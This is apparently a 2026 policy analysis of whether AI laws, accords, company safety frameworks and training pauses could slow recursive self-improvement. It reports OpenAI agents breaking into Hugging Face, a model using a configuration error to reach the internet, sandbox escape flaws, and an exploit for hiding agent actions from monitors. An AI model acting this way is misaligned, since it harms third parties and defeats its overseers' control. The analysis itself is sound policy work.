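Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

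Models are allowed to exceed the threshold, and the leading ones have done so for years. A company that puts such a model through another round of reinforcement learning has to keep its risk assessment up to date, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. The fine-tunes in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues usually took less than 1% of the original computation, which here would be less than 3 × 10^23 operations, under a thirtieth of the threshold. The rule could apply to an outsider who ran reinforcement learning on a very large scale. It makes no difference to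 OpenAI or Anthropic, because they are already the providers of the models they fine-tune.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. This is a serious power over sales, but it would affect a take-off only indirectly. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's recitals also exclude some models that a company uses only for its internal processes. A company that kept its best research model to itself would therefore have a good argument that the Act didn't apply. But if a company plans to sell a model in Europe, the Commission expects it to assess systemic risk from the start of pre-training.

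Losing European customers would leave a company with less money for computers, which might slow it down over several years. The loss would matter much less in a take-off that lasted months.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statute counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward that total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by moving computation out of the original run. For example, a base model trained with 0.95 × 10^26 operations would exceed the threshold if its developer used another 0.1 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning. But the definition doesn't mention the computation used to generate artificial training data, which the European count includes.

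SB 53 also covers internal use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons and models that evade their developer's control, but not a sudden rise in the speed of research. A company could therefore be several months into a take-off and still comply, as long as it honestly reported that it judged the listed risks to be low.

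California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which includes breaking the company's own published framework, but it can't order a halt. Companies' written policies therefore matter more than they used to. If a company promises to stop at some threshold, the state can enforce that promise until the company withdraws it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and replaced most of the bill with provisions close to California's, including those on how to count fine-tuning and on internal use. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident.

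Illinois's SB 315 could affect the pace of a take-off only if it went further than these two laws and gave someone the power to refuse permission, including for models that a company uses only for its own research.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no penalty. Amodei says it calls for steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed earlier that month. Evaluators don't slow research by themselves, but they might notice a take-off before the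 public did, and any later limit on the pace of research would depend on people in that position.

A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. Amodei applauds the channel. Neither the channel nor the talks restrict anyone's training, but the two governments could build on them if they ever wanted to negotiate a verified slowdown.

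### What company policies require

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For self-improvement, the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

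GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, and the company released it. The safeguards are meant to address sabotage and escape. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi, a model might alter test results, plant flaws in research software, or obtain passwords or copies of model weights. A well-behaved model that made research five times faster would not trigger these safeguards, so the High threshold does little to slow a take-off.

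The safeguards take computation away from research. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the model use it monitors. If a company monitored all its automated researchers this way, the same computers could run about 17% fewer of them. An 11-day stop takes up 3% of a year, so permanent monitoring could easily slow research more than a short pause does.

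Nobody has yet seen what OpenAI does when a model reaches Critical for self-improvement, but there is a precedent in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level, and it began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with its most dangerous abilities restricted. The finding led to under four weeks of extra security work before release. OpenAI might treat self-improvement more strictly, but this precedent is a reason to doubt that a Critical rating would end development.

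The definition of Critical for self-improvement could also delay the rating, because one of its two criteria requires progress to be five times as fast for several months. After three months, a company would already have made as much progress as it used to make in 15. The other criterion, fully automated research, might give an earlier warning.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published risk reports and safety plans. By Amodei's account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have a lead large enough to require a pause.

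In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By November, METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold for automated research. Under the old approach, this might have raised the question of whether the company had to stop, but now it mainly means that Anthropic has more to explain. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this leaves the judgement with the company.

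### What stopped, and for how long

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet, then let tasks resume one at a time. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

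In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It resumed both on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic's best-known pause had no such trigger. The company delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company first wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic had also restricted some of its reinforcement learning in the summer, as it reported in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

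| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier models in research clusters running code or using internet tools | Varied by task; some work was still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Not stated; still on hold on 18 August |
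| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's six-week delay, the longest of these with a stated length, probably slowed the feedback loop the least. Post-training and automated research can continue during such a delay, so Lifland estimates that a six-week delay causes a setback of only two or three days. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September interrupted both halves of the loop: the training that improves current models and the use of those models as researchers. A rule meant to stop a take-off from existing technology would resemble OpenAI's pause more than Anthropic's delay, but it would have to last much longer.

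Anthropic's other measures may matter more than its delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training and running models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. Before adding a significant new algorithm to training, Anthropic also assesses whether the algorithm is safe and whether people can monitor the resulting model. This is one of the few measures of 2026 that could directly slow algorithmic progress, although Anthropic decides which algorithms pass.

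Anthropic's new measures include a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). This rule has a similar weakness, because safety work is exempt and the line between safety research and capability research is often unclear. For example, researchers who use the new model to find out why training makes models deceptive may also learn how to train better ones.

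Both companies also held back finished models. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and it says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow releases. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June. Customers noticed these delays more than any change to a training schedule, but the delays may not have affected research, because a company can keep using a model internally. It may even have more computers available for experiments if fewer customers are using them.

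### Could anyone check?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that no one outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. The post still accepts that something in the schedule changed, because the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

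Its author also suspects a commercial motive. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's essay, and rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. A stock index added the company that same day, which forces some funds to buy the shares, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. Investors at least didn't treat the six-week delay as a large financial loss.

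OpenAI's September pause left more public evidence. The company had its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's maintainers have since released new versions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes.

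### Whether progress slowed

No published measurement shows that the pauses changed the trend, and such a result would be surprising. Epoch AI puts recent growth in its Capabilities Index at about 14 points a year. Even if all progress had stopped, OpenAI's 11-day pause would have held the index back by about 0.4 points, its two-week pause by about 0.5, and a six-week halt by about 1.6. Epoch's score for o1 alone differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its tables. If Lifland is right about the effect of delaying pre-training, Anthropic's six-week pause will hold the index back by only about 0.1 points, too little to detect.

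METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled doesn't show whether the restrictions slowed progress either. METR stopped collecting data at the end of October, before the postponed run was due to start. Its eleven weeks of data collection do overlap with Anthropic's summer restrictions on reinforcement learning, and the pace was still fast. But METR was comparing periods of a year or more, so a few weeks of partial restrictions would barely affect the result.

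GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released after the September pause, doesn't settle the matter. Even a model clearly below the company's old trend would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI had also changed its security, monitoring and release standards.

Other companies didn't pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan news site Freedom Bunker. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. When one company pauses for a few weeks, the best available model may come from another.

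### The opposition to binding limits

The most powerful opponent of a slowdown is President Trump, who thinks the United States has to win a race against China. That argument is much weaker against an agreement that binds both countries, so the talks with China could matter even though they restrict nothing so far.

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is a fair criticism of a waiting period that an agency could extend. An official who dislikes a company, or wants to please its competitor, could keep the company's newest model out of research for months. Fixed limits on extensions and appeals to a court would reduce this danger, but they would also make it harder to act quickly when a delay was needed.

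Le Pogam also thinks that regulating frontier companies lets incumbents, with their many lawyers, write the rules and shut everyone else out. Existing laws provide limited evidence for this. California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so they don't apply to small start-ups. A speed limit on self-improvement would also restrict the leading companies most, since they gain most from using their own newest models. His worry is more plausible for a standard that the leading companies design among themselves.

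People also disagree about who should make the rules. Some federal laws prevent states from passing stricter ones, which is called pre-emption. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes broad pre-emption and describes his five principles as a minimum. If Congress set a weak national standard that overrode state laws, even the reporting duties in California and New York could disappear.

OpenAI supports shared limits but doesn't specify how they would be enforced. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on a proposal by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the company says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. That disadvantage and uncertainty are a reason for common rules.

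However, the measure OpenAI prefers would be a poor guide to a take-off from fine-tuning. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the model's average prediction error, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. It tracks pre-training well, because pre-training reduces that error directly. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Unless the other evaluations detected the improvement, a company could use reinforcement learning to turn the same base model into a much better researcher while staying within the limit.
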